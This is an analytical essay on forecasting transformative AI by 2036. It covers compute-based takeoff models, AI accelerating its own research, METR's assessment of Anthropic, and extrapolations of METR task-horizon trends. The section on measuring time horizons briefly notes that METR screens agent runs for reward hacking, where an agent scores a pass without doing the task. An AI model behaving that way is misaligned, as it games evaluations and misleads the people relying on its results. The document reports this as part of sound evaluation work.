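The first was to replace growth in effective compute of about 2.5x a year with about 12x, using Epoch AI's estimates for training compute and algorithms. From a starting point of 10^27 FLOP in 2024, measured with 2022 algorithms, reaching 10^36 takes nearly 23 years at 2.5x a year and a little over eight at 12x. In the simulation, where growth rates change over time, the new figures moved full automation from 2040 to late 2034. (The 2040 date comes from a single run with best-guess inputs, so it differs from the Monte Carlo median.)

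The second change lowered the compute requirement for full automation. The update estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks (plausible range 1% to 10%). On Davidson's curve, going from 1% to 100% automation takes about six orders of magnitude more compute, and going from 2.5% to 100% takes slightly more than five. Starting from 10^27 FLOP, this gives a requirement of about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, roughly 1/5,000 of Davidson's median. This change alone moved the projected date of full automation to 2032, and the two changes together moved it to late 2028.

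The update then allowed for slower growth as training runs become too expensive and worked out three scenarios, partly outside the simulation.

| Scenario | AI research tasks automatable in 2024 | Gap from 1% to 100% | Growth in compute and algorithms | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10% | 4.5 orders of magnitude | No slowdown | End of 2026 |
| Central | 2.5% | 6 | Modest slowdown | 2027–2028 |
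| Conservative | 1% | 8 | Falls to 1.5x a year each | 2035–2036 |

The headline date of about 2030 is close to the average of the three scenarios' dates. The update gave no probabilities for the scenarios, and the aggressive one has failed or is about to fail. All three dates fall before the end of 2036, but one person chose the scenarios to illustrate a range, so their agreement doesn't make the milestone nearly certain by then.

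Davidson's results give a rough way to convert the new dates into probabilities. His Monte Carlo median came about three years after his best-guess run. If the same difference held, faster growth alone would put the median around 2038, and both changes together around 2032. The probability by 2036 would then be somewhat below 50% in the first case and above 50% in the second.

The estimate of 2.5% is hard to check, but the date does not depend on it much. With 1% instead, the requirement rises to about 5 × 10^32 FLOP, which delays the date by less than five months at 12x growth a year. The size of the remaining gap matters more. Two extra orders of magnitude would add almost two years at 12x a year and five years at 2.5x. The update also measured progress on AI research tasks and applied the result to the whole economy, although in Davidson's model AI research is easier to automate than other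 work. The update's requirement is therefore probably too low.

Keeping efficiency growing at 3x a year is also hard. In Davidson's model, each doubling of research input yields 1.25 doublings of efficiency, so research input must grow 2.4x a year (2.4^1.25 ≈ 3). No company can expand its research that quickly for long without automating much of it.

The conservative scenario depends on such automation to produce transformative AI by 2036. In 2035, its training compute is 1,000 times GPT-4's roughly 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and better algorithms multiply that by a few hundred. This brings effective compute to around 10^31 FLOP, four orders of magnitude short of the 10^35 the scenario requires. AI that speeds up its own development closes the gap in about a year.

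### GATE and the wider economy

Davidson sets the growth of investment by hand, before and after wake-up, whereas GATE calculates it from the choices of an imaginary planner. Each year the planner divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, hardware research and software research to maximise the value of consumption over the long run. AI systems raise output, and the planner can reinvest some of the gain in more AI. Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed the paper for Epoch AI, thought GATE was better than Davidson's model at representing this cycle, in which money earned from automation funds more chip factories.

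No new tasks become automatable until effective compute comes within a chosen gap of T, the amount needed to automate all tasks. From that point to T, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates an equal share of the tasks that were left when the gap began. If the gap is four orders of magnitude and almost no tasks are automated at the start, each tenfold increase would automate about a quarter of all tasks.

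Compute here includes some of the computing power used to run a model after training, because a model that works longer on a problem can do harder tasks. In the paper's example, using 100 times as much computing power per task improves capability as much as ten times as much training. Epoch AI limits this substitution to a few orders of magnitude, so a developer still needs large training runs.

Rapid expansion is also expensive in GATE. Under the default settings, expanding the world's AI computing capacity by a quarter in one year costs about twice the normal price of the hardware, and doubling it costs ten times the normal price. Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed the paper, called its adjustment-cost assumptions controversial, but he valued having explicit formulas to argue about. If chip-makers can expand more cheaply than this, GATE's dates are too late.

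The paper also limits how much better algorithms can raise efficiency after 2025. The default limit is a factor of 10,000 in its table of inputs but 100,000 in the text. The growth rate falls steadily as efficiency nears the limit, and has halved when efficiency is halfway there on a logarithmic scale. At a constant 3x a year, efficiency would grow by a factor of 10,000 in a little over eight years, so the lower limit would slow progress well before 2036. Epoch AI describes the number as highly speculative and allows values from 50 to 100,000,000.

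Each run of GATE produces a single path, so the model gives no probability of transformative AI by 2036 unless someone supplies distributions for its inputs. According to its announcement, even under conservative assumptions, such as modest returns to research, the world could assemble enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades, or by about 2045. That result is compatible with either a high or a low probability for 2036.

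Three optional additions make the simulation less aggressive. The first makes the planner undervalue research, as private companies do when others benefit from their discoveries. The second makes the planner unsure whether automation will stall before reaching every task, and the third prevents displaced workers from changing jobs. With all three switched on, Epoch AI still found explosive economic growth around the time of full automation, and growth of 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks. This test doesn't show how far the additions delay full automation. They cannot prevent it, because every task in the simulation is eventually automatable, even when the planner is unsure of this.

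The default run also starts with an implausible level of investment. The planner immediately devotes 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, to AI development, while Epoch AI estimates that actual spending on AI computing in 2024 was about $200 billion. Starting with so much investment will tend to bring full automation too early. Epoch AI acknowledges that the result is unrealistic and says in its documentation that GATE's outputs are not its own forecasts. Its 2025 impact report listed calibration against real data among the remaining tasks.

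GATE's dates could be too late because it simplifies research input to money, with no separate term for AI systems doing research. AI therefore speeds up its own development mainly by making the economy richer, while in Davidson's model it also does research directly.

### Comparisons with the brain

The most common criticism of these simulations is that, despite their detailed economics, they depend on a quantity nobody has measured, the compute required to train AGI. Davidson's model has about sixteen main inputs and fifty others, but the date of AGI is most sensitive to this training requirement, and modelling the path to AGI in more detail doesn't make the requirement more certain. With so many inputs to choose, a modeller can also unintentionally adjust them until the date looks reasonable.

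Defenders of the brain comparison can point to a successful prediction. According to the GATE paper, Moravec calculated in 1976 that the brain's visual cortex was about 1.6 million times as powerful as the computer vision systems of the day. At the pace of hardware progress then expected, computers would close that gap in about 40 years, and computer vision did become impressive around 2016. This is some evidence that comparisons with the brain can give the right order of magnitude. But because it is a single success, picked out afterwards, and concerns a narrow ability, it gives little support to any particular estimate of the compute needed for all cognitive work.

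The "crunch time" update is a better reply because it replaces the comparison with an estimate of what AI can already do. The remaining distance is still a guess, but forecasters can correct it as each new model comes out. Davidson's distribution for the requirement, by contrast, uses the performance of existing systems only to rule out requirements that developers have already passed.

### Odd behaviour in the code

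Some of the model's results come from how its code fills in the points between its main inputs. Davidson specifies the compute needed to automate 100% of tasks and the gap between that and the compute needed for 20%. For smaller shares, the code divides the 100% requirement by a power of the seventh root of the gap. The power is 7 for 20% of tasks, which gives the whole gap, and 9.5 for 5%.

Suppose a forecaster raises the compute requirement for the hardest tasks 1,000-fold but keeps the requirement for 20% of tasks at 10^32 FLOP. The full requirement rises from 10^36 to 10^39 FLOP, and the gap between the 20% and full requirements grows from four orders of magnitude to seven. As a result, the formula lowers the threshold for 5% of tasks by a factor of roughly twelve, from about 4 × 10^30 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP. In the simulation, wake-up then occurs about two and a half years earlier, and investment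 accelerates sooner.

The same rule affects the date of AGI. If the gap shrinks almost to nothing while the 20% threshold stays at 10^32 FLOP, AGI arrives a little over a year earlier in the original code and 3.4 years earlier in an alternative version that leaves the thresholds below 20% unchanged. Differences of this size affect a probability for 2036, though they are small compared with the decades of uncertainty in the Monte Carlo results.

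Davidson replies that the rule is reasonable in some cases. If tasks above the 20% mark need similar amounts of compute, tasks below it may well do so too. However, he expects the gap between 1% and 20% to be at least about as large as the gap between 20% and 100%, which the default curve contradicts. He seems to have chosen the curve partly for convenience. Epoch AI describes the code in its *Full Takeoff Model* repository as work in progress that needs cleaning up.

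### What the simulations leave out

Davidson says his model omits several things, including possible shortages of training data or training environments and delays between developing an AI system and deploying it. Both of these omissions make its dates too early. GATE also leaves out data. According to the GATE paper, delays in moving data between chips could also severely limit training runs beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP. That range is far below Davidson's median requirement, so better algorithms would have to make up much of the difference.

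The inputs may also depend on one another in ways the simulation does not represent. Davidson concluded that, for a fixed AGI requirement, a slower takeoff means an earlier AGI, because AI capable of speeding up research must then arrive sooner. This follows when a user changes only the gap. But whatever slows the takeoff might also slow research. For instance, if good data for difficult tasks is scarce, AI could handle the easy tasks for years while investors lose interest, and AGI would arrive later.

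New kinds of work cause a similar problem. The model's tasks are those of 2020, but automation may create jobs that AI cannot yet do. Davidson suggests allowing for this by raising the requirement so that it covers any new tasks, and by giving automated tasks less weight in total output. But the number of new tasks depends on how long automation takes, so a user would have to forecast the course of automation before choosing the requirement, which is itself an input to the model's forecast of automation.

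## How partial automation of AI research speeds up its own completion

AI can help with research long before it can do all of it, and that help makes full automation arrive sooner. As AI becomes more capable, it takes over some research tasks, and the people who used to do them concentrate on the rest. Algorithms then improve faster, which raises effective compute and lets AI take over more tasks. The Full Takeoff Model and GATE both include this feedback loop, though it is weaker in GATE.

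### From automation share to research speed

The automation share, f, is the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do, with each task weighted by the human working time it used to take. Suppose a project takes 100 days of human work, and AI learns to do the tasks that filled 50 of them. If every project still needs every task, and AI's part takes no human time, the project now takes 50 days of human work. The same staff can therefore finish twice as many projects. In general, a project needs a fraction 1 − f of the original human time, so

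labour speed-up = 1 / (1 − f)

Software progress speeds up by less than this, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Modellers often represent this by raising labour to a power below one, called the labour exponent. With an exponent of 0.25, it takes 16 times as much labour to double research output.

| Automation share, f | Labour speed-up | Research output with exponent 0.25 | Research output with exponent 0.5 |
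|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2x | 1.2x | 1.4x |
| 0.9 | 10x | 1.8x | 3.2x |
| 0.99 | 100x | 3.2x | 10x |

The exponent of 0.25 is a cautious illustrative value, not a measured one. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) treats labour and computing power as about equally important, which implies an exponent of 0.5. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses 0.55, from a model by Ryan Greenblatt.

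The effect is small at first because automating half of the tasks only halves the human work. Going from 99% to 99.9% automation removes less than 1% of the original work, but it cuts the remaining human work by a factor of ten. With an exponent of 0.25, each tenfold cut multiplies research output by 1.8. At full automation (f = 1), the formula gives an infinite speed-up, so it no longer applies. The pace then depends on how fast the AI systems work and how much computing power they have.

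The formula exaggerates the speed-up if people have to check AI's work. Suppose checking takes a tenth of the time that people once spent on the automated tasks. At 90% automation, the labour speed-up is then 5.3x instead of 10x. At 99% it is only 9.2x instead of 100x, because nearly all the remaining human work is checking. The last stages of automation therefore depend on how much of AI's work researchers can trust without checking it.

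The formula can also underestimate the speedup, because researchers can change how they work when some tasks start to take much less effort. For example, they might run many more tests instead of thinking longer about which test to run. Code output at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives some evidence of this. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. A reader commenting on an analysis by Kwa (2026) points out that if coding had been half of the work and every project needed a fixed amount of code, code output could at most have doubled. Either projects now use more code, or much of the new code is padding or waste.

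Kwa, a researcher at METR, assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Every standard economic model he tried then implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. In one model, where coding is half of the work, eight times as much code multiplies output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

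### How far the loop moves the date

Faster research does not by itself make training compute grow faster. If compute grows 4x a year and algorithmic efficiency 3x, efficiency accounts for about 44% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. If algorithmic efficiency then improves 1.8 times as fast as usual, effective compute grows only about 1.35 times as fast. The 3.2x speed-up at 99% automation makes it grow only about twice as fast.

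Suppose that full automation is ten years away without the loop, that f starts at zero, and that f rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. Adding the loop shortens the wait to 8.9 years with a labour exponent of 0.25, and to 7.9 years with an exponent of 0.5. With the lower exponent, automating the first half of the tasks takes about two months less than without the loop, and automating the second half takes about eleven months less.

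The loop raises the probability of transformative AI by 2036 by shortening Monte Carlo runs that would otherwise end soon after that year. A run that starts at the end of 2026 and takes eleven years without the loop misses the deadline by a year. With an exponent of 0.25, the same run takes 9.8 years and meets it. In this example, the loop adds to the 2036 probability whatever the forecast had placed between the start of 2037 and early 2038, and an exponent of 0.5 extends that range to late 2039. The gain is larger if AI already does much of the research, but only if the assumed growth rates don't already include AI's help.

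The loop matters far more when other sources of growth are weak. In the conservative scenario of the "crunch time" update, the loop closes the last four orders of magnitude in about a year. If compute and algorithms kept growing at the scenario's 1.5x a year each without the loop, closing that gap would take more than eleven years, and full automation would arrive in about 2046.

In Davidson's main Monte Carlo results, the median time from 20% to 100% automation is 2.9 years. Without the 2.5-fold shortening he attributes to partial automation of research and the wider economy, it would be about 7.3 years. Delaying every run by the difference would lower the probability of AGI by the end of 2036 from 33% to about 21%. The true reduction is probably smaller, because runs that reach AGI early tend to go from 20% to 100% automation quickly, so losing the speedup would delay them less. Part of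 the reduction would also come from losing the effect of automation in the wider economy.

In GATE, the low exponent on research spending weakens the loop. Ten times the budget makes software progress only about 1.4 times as fast.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that the loop has started. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR for the work but supplied free use of its models.

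METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score. Since October 2025 the score has risen about 1.9 times as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. From this and other evidence, METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

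The confidence interval does not cover every source of uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' ability, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. The benchmarks are also close to saturation, meaning the best models already solve most of the problems. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like acceleration.

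Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x. He thinks one could argue from the public models alone that a single strong model caused a one-off jump and that the rate of progress had not otherwise changed.

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If that means 80% of the increase above the old pace, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. In a report published in April 2026, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These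 models may be one of those other factors, since a new training method can speed up progress even if AI didn't do the research.

According to METR, AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers told METR of "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

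Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. Midway through the work, it also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work.

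Anthropic's figures were close to METR's. In August, its public risk report said AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called it more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97x from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

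The difference between 1.4x and 1.9x can determine whether a milestone arrives by 2036. A milestone that would take fifteen years from the end of 2026 at the old pace would arrive in late 2034 at 1.9x and in the autumn of 2037 at 1.4x. Both dates assume that the faster pace holds and that progress on benchmarks carries over to the milestone. METR is unsure how closely its benchmark results track ability in real-world work.

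### What twice the pace implies for researchers

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, argues that AI must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Capability comes from both training compute and better algorithms, and researchers improve only the algorithms. For overall progress to double, algorithms must improve three times as fast if they account for half of all progress, or 2.5 times as fast if they account for two-thirds. To allow for uncertainty about the acceleration and AI's share of it, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

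With a labour exponent of 0.5, labour must be multiplied by the square of that speed-up, a factor of 4 to 9. Faster progress also uses up the easier improvements sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more and more labour. Cotra therefore puts the present labour uplift at about 10x, although she considers this very uncertain. Under the 1/(1 − f) rule, that would correspond to 90% automation if no time were spent on checking.

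Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12x, close to Cotra's estimate, but such reports are weak evidence. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

Cotra's calculation also tests the labour exponent. If the exponent were 0.25, making algorithms improve two to three times as fast would take 16 to 81 times as much labour, a larger increase than Anthropic's employees report. If METR is right about the pace and about AI's share of the acceleration, 0.25 is probably too low and the table's 0.5 column is closer to the truth.

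Tadepalli disputes AI's share because when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments, which also speeds up progress. In the model he uses, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, which would turn METR's 80% into 44%. Tadepalli likewise concludes that AI's direct share is below half.

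If he is right, part of the acceleration will last only as long as Anthropic can keep expanding its experiments at the faster rate. A forecaster who attributes all of the acceleration to AI would then overestimate how much AI speeds up its own development. The milestone could still arrive early, because computing power for experiments has grown, whatever the reason for buying it.

### Google DeepMind and the evidence on developers

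By contrast, *Gemini 4 Argon*, a Google DeepMind safety report from October 2026, reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company. It found that AI was automating some parts of the research but humans remained involved. Decrypt reported that month that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate.

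These findings are compatible with the 1/(1 − f) rule. Writing code is only one part of research, and if people still have to guide and review most of the work, AI can write nearly every line without freeing much of their time. With a low labour exponent, even 50% automation would raise research output by only about a fifth, which would be hard to detect in a capability index.

Seven weeks after the first Gemini 4 release, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He did not say that the process runs without people. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) describes AI systems helping researchers design architectures, generate training data and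 debug new models.

It is more likely that the two statements describe different things than that the laboratory's position changed within weeks, because his remarks covered all four Gemini 4 models released between October 13 and November 18, including Argon, the subject of the October report. AI can shorten the time between releases, or do a growing share of the work, without yet making capability rise faster from year to year. The safety report is more direct evidence on the question that matters for forecasts, and he gave no comparable measurement in the interview. DeepMind's experience therefore remains a reason not to assume that every leading developer has sped up as much as Anthropic.

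METR's controlled studies of software developers are another reason for caution, mainly about self-reported gains. In a randomised trial published in July 2025, sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR's follow-up data from early 2026 suggested a speed-up, but probably understated it because the data left out tasks that many developers were by then unwilling to do without AI.

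The slowdown found in 2025 is weak evidence about the uplift in late 2026, because the tools are now far more capable and Anthropic's researchers use them very differently. The gap between people's beliefs and the measured effect is more relevant. If people can be wrong even about whether AI helps them, we cannot tell from a self-reported uplift of 12x whether the true figure is 4x or 10x.

### Will computing power hold research back?

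In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) responds to METR's assessment by updating strongly towards AI fully automating AI research sooner, but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion, in which progress then keeps accelerating until AI reaches superintelligence. The timing of automation affects the 2036 probability more directly, because an explosion mainly affects how soon later milestones follow.

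He divides the loop into three stages and asks how the assessment changes his view of each:

- **More capable AI provides more research labour.** This link is much stronger than he thought, because a moderate rise in capability was enough to produce a large rise in labour.
- **More labour produces more total research effort.** This link is also somewhat stronger than he thought, but a shortage of computing power for experiments could still weaken it later.
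- **More research effort produces more capable AI.** Here he makes only a small update, because some recent progress came from new methods such as reinforcement learning, and not from extra effort.

The second link is the one in dispute. If research needed labour and experiments in fixed proportions, speeding up labour alone would barely help, because there wouldn't be enough computing power to test the extra ideas. Davidson argues that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled while growth in compute has not accelerated, and that this rules out the strictest versions of this view. Tadepalli's argument weakens that inference. If Anthropic also expanded its experiments faster than before, the doubling doesn't show how much extra labour could have achieved without that expansion.

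Davidson considers a later bottleneck plausible. Some algorithms may also show their value only in very large training runs, so adding researchers would not help find them until the company had more computing power. METR did not foresee a bottleneck, which he considers evidence against one, but not proof. He is less confident that progress will keep accelerating than the AI Futures Project, which revised its forecasts after the assessment. Even if progress does not keep accelerating, he expects full automation of AI research to make it two to three times as fast.

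Cotra argues that if better AI speeds up researchers, and faster researchers produce better AI, then projecting the recent acceleration forward implies superintelligence within a year. She calls this the naive extrapolation. Mowshowitz quotes a similar projection by the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly approach full automation by the end of that year.

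Cotra's own account of the uplift gives a reason to doubt her extrapolation. Faster progress uses up the easier improvements sooner, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold the pace at twice its old level. Accelerating beyond that takes even faster growth in research labour, and computing power for experiments may not keep up. One year of data from one company cannot show whether AI's contribution will grow fast enough to overcome these limits. But a forecast for 2036 can be right even if the extrapolation is wrong, because a milestone that arrives six or eight years later than the naive projection would still fall before the deadline.

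### Limits to research in parallel

Besides computing power, the difficulty of coordinating virtual researchers could also limit progress. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, bases this argument on the difference between goods and ideas. Two identical factories make twice as many goods as one, but two teams that discover the same algorithm have achieved no more than one team would have.

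In standard models of automated research, progress can become arbitrarily fast if the research effort is large enough. Trammell thinks this is implausible. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test each improvement, probably over several rounds. AI research also has steps that must happen in order. Some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once but don't make any single run finish sooner. Researchers also have to learn from one another's results and avoid duplicating work.

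He therefore adds a ceiling on how much research effort can be useful at one time. Better tools, such as systems that coordinate teams of AI agents, raise the ceiling. What happens after full automation depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as research effort, the standard models' results still hold. If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than technology as a whole, progress still explodes, but later. If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without causing continued acceleration.

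If existing tools could support at most 20 times the original research labour, 99% automation with an exponent of 0.25 would raise output by 2.1x instead of the 3.2x in the earlier table. At 90% automation, the labour speed-up is only 10x, so this ceiling would have no effect.

Cotra's 10x uplift is also less affected by this limit than a tenfold increase in staff would be. She describes it as each researcher living through ten days of work for every day that passes outside, so there is no larger team to coordinate. But people who think ten times as fast still have to wait for their experiments to finish. If a project needs a long sequence of experiments, waiting will take up a larger share of its time as the human work shrinks.

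Trammell still expects automated research to speed up innovation greatly, and probably to produce an explosion. Automated researchers can share code and experiment logs without years of training, and they can become more intelligent as well as more numerous. Copies of the same model currently tend to make the same mistakes, but developers may be able to make them more diverse than a human team.

He proposes an experiment that could measure the ceiling. Researchers would give growing numbers of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and record how much they achieve in a fixed time. Until someone measures this, forecasters have to guess how quickly the later milestones could follow a Superhuman AI Researcher. The ceiling matters less for when that system arrives, because the number of virtual researchers grows most sharply once people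 are no longer needed.

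## Task-horizon trends: measuring and extrapolating the length of tasks AI agents complete

The simplest task-horizon forecasts need no training requirement, because they only extend the trend in METR's time horizons.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The suite METR introduced in January 2026 contains 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person seconds and the longest about 30 hours. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result.

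According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR measures the length of a task by paying skilled professionals, with an average of about five years of relevant experience, to complete it as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agent. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. About four people typically try each task, according to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), but 29% of the tasks have no usable human times, so METR uses an expert's estimate instead.

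An agent then makes six independent attempts at every task. METR checks suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score without doing the task as intended. It then fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log2(t)

p is the probability of success and t is the time the task takes a human. α rises with the agent's ability, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At 50% success the left-hand side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80% success the left-hand side is ln(4), or about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/β). For example, if β is 0.6, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has an 80% horizon of about 8 hours.

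The horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. At the 50% horizon, an agent's chance of success still varies from task to task. GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

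Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole dataset. If repeated attempts were independent, an agent would pass every attempt or fail every attempt on about 60% of tasks. The actual figure is 83%, so retrying a failed task helps less than you would expect from the average success rate.

METR counts work as a single task only if it is coherent and people could not easily split it into independent parts. A set of a thousand one-hour mathematics problems therefore counts as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times. A horizon of 100 work-years would mean completing a single project of that size, which is much harder than completing many small ones.

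### From a seven-month doubling time to about four months

In its first paper on the subject, in March 2025, METR found that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached about an hour. METR calculated that if the trend continued and the results carried over to real software work, AI could within five years automate many software tasks that take a person a month. A month is about 167 working hours, or 7.4 doublings from one hour, which would take a little over four years at seven months each.

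Growth in task length soon sped up. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. A trend line fitted to results from the larger suite gives a doubling time of about four months, according to *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*.

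In January 2026, Cotra made a public forecast based on the trend. The longest measured horizon was then about five hours, and the long-run trend implied slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year. She allowed for some acceleration and gave a median of 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40. Within weeks, METR estimated the horizon of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, and by March Cotra considered her forecast much too low.

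The 95% confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even the lower bound implies fast growth, since going from one hour in February 2025 to 5.3 hours a year later takes 2.4 doublings, or one every five months.

The interval was wide because METR was running out of tasks that were difficult enough. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated by February. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

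METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that requires judgement than at coding.

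### Checks on the measurement

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a human needs for a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on all 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight-line relationship with a spline, a curve that can bend to fit the data. They also used item-response theory, a method from educational testing, to estimate the difficulty of each task and the ability of each AI system at the same time.

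They found that task difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and rises almost linearly outside that range. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their models predicted results on held-out tasks better than the baseline on all twelve measures. For some systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the new estimates fall outside METR's original confidence intervals.

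This correction mainly affects the earlier part of the trend. The best systems had horizons above 30 minutes by early 2025, so the recent four-month doubling time comes from the part of the scale where each doubling is about equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted each system's estimated ability instead of its horizon and rescaled the result, the points almost coincided with METR's.

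They are more doubtful about extending the measure beyond 30 hours, because difficulty may not keep rising linearly with the logarithm of human time. Another range of task lengths where difficulty barely rises would make the horizon grow quickly without much gain in ability, while a range where it rises steeply would slow the horizon's growth even as AI kept improving.

METR treats the time humans take to complete each task as exactly known. A second check, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), carried the uncertainty in these times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less certain. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people raised or lowered them by a factor of 2.3.

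If the human times are all off by the same factor, every horizon shifts by that factor and the doubling time stays the same, but a percentage error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's more skilled participants tended to get the harder tasks. If they did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, recent horizons are too low, and the true doubling time is shorter than the measured one.

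Choices in fitting the curve matter more as agents get closer to completing the longest tasks in the suite. In March 2026, METR fixed a mistake in regularization, a technique that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme (METR, 2026). The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones.

The results from the two METR suites also confirm each other less than they appear to, because the suites overlap. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reports that they share 155 tasks and 1,707 individual runs.

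### Extending the trend to 2036

With a constant doubling time, the date on which the horizon reaches a chosen target is

date = now + doubling time × log2(target horizon / current horizon)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings still needed. The example below starts from a horizon of 40 hours, one working week, in late November 2026. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February, a doubling time of 7 months would put the frontier at about 31 hours now, and a doubling time of 3.6 months would put it at about 75, so 40 is a moderate starting point.

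A work-year is about 2,000 hours, or 50 times the starting horizon, so reaching it takes 5.6 doublings. A project of 100 work-years, such as 20 people working for five years, is 5,000 times the starting horizon and takes 12.3 doublings to reach.

| Doubling time | Growth in horizon per year | One work-year | 100 work-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 10x | July 2028 | July 2030 |
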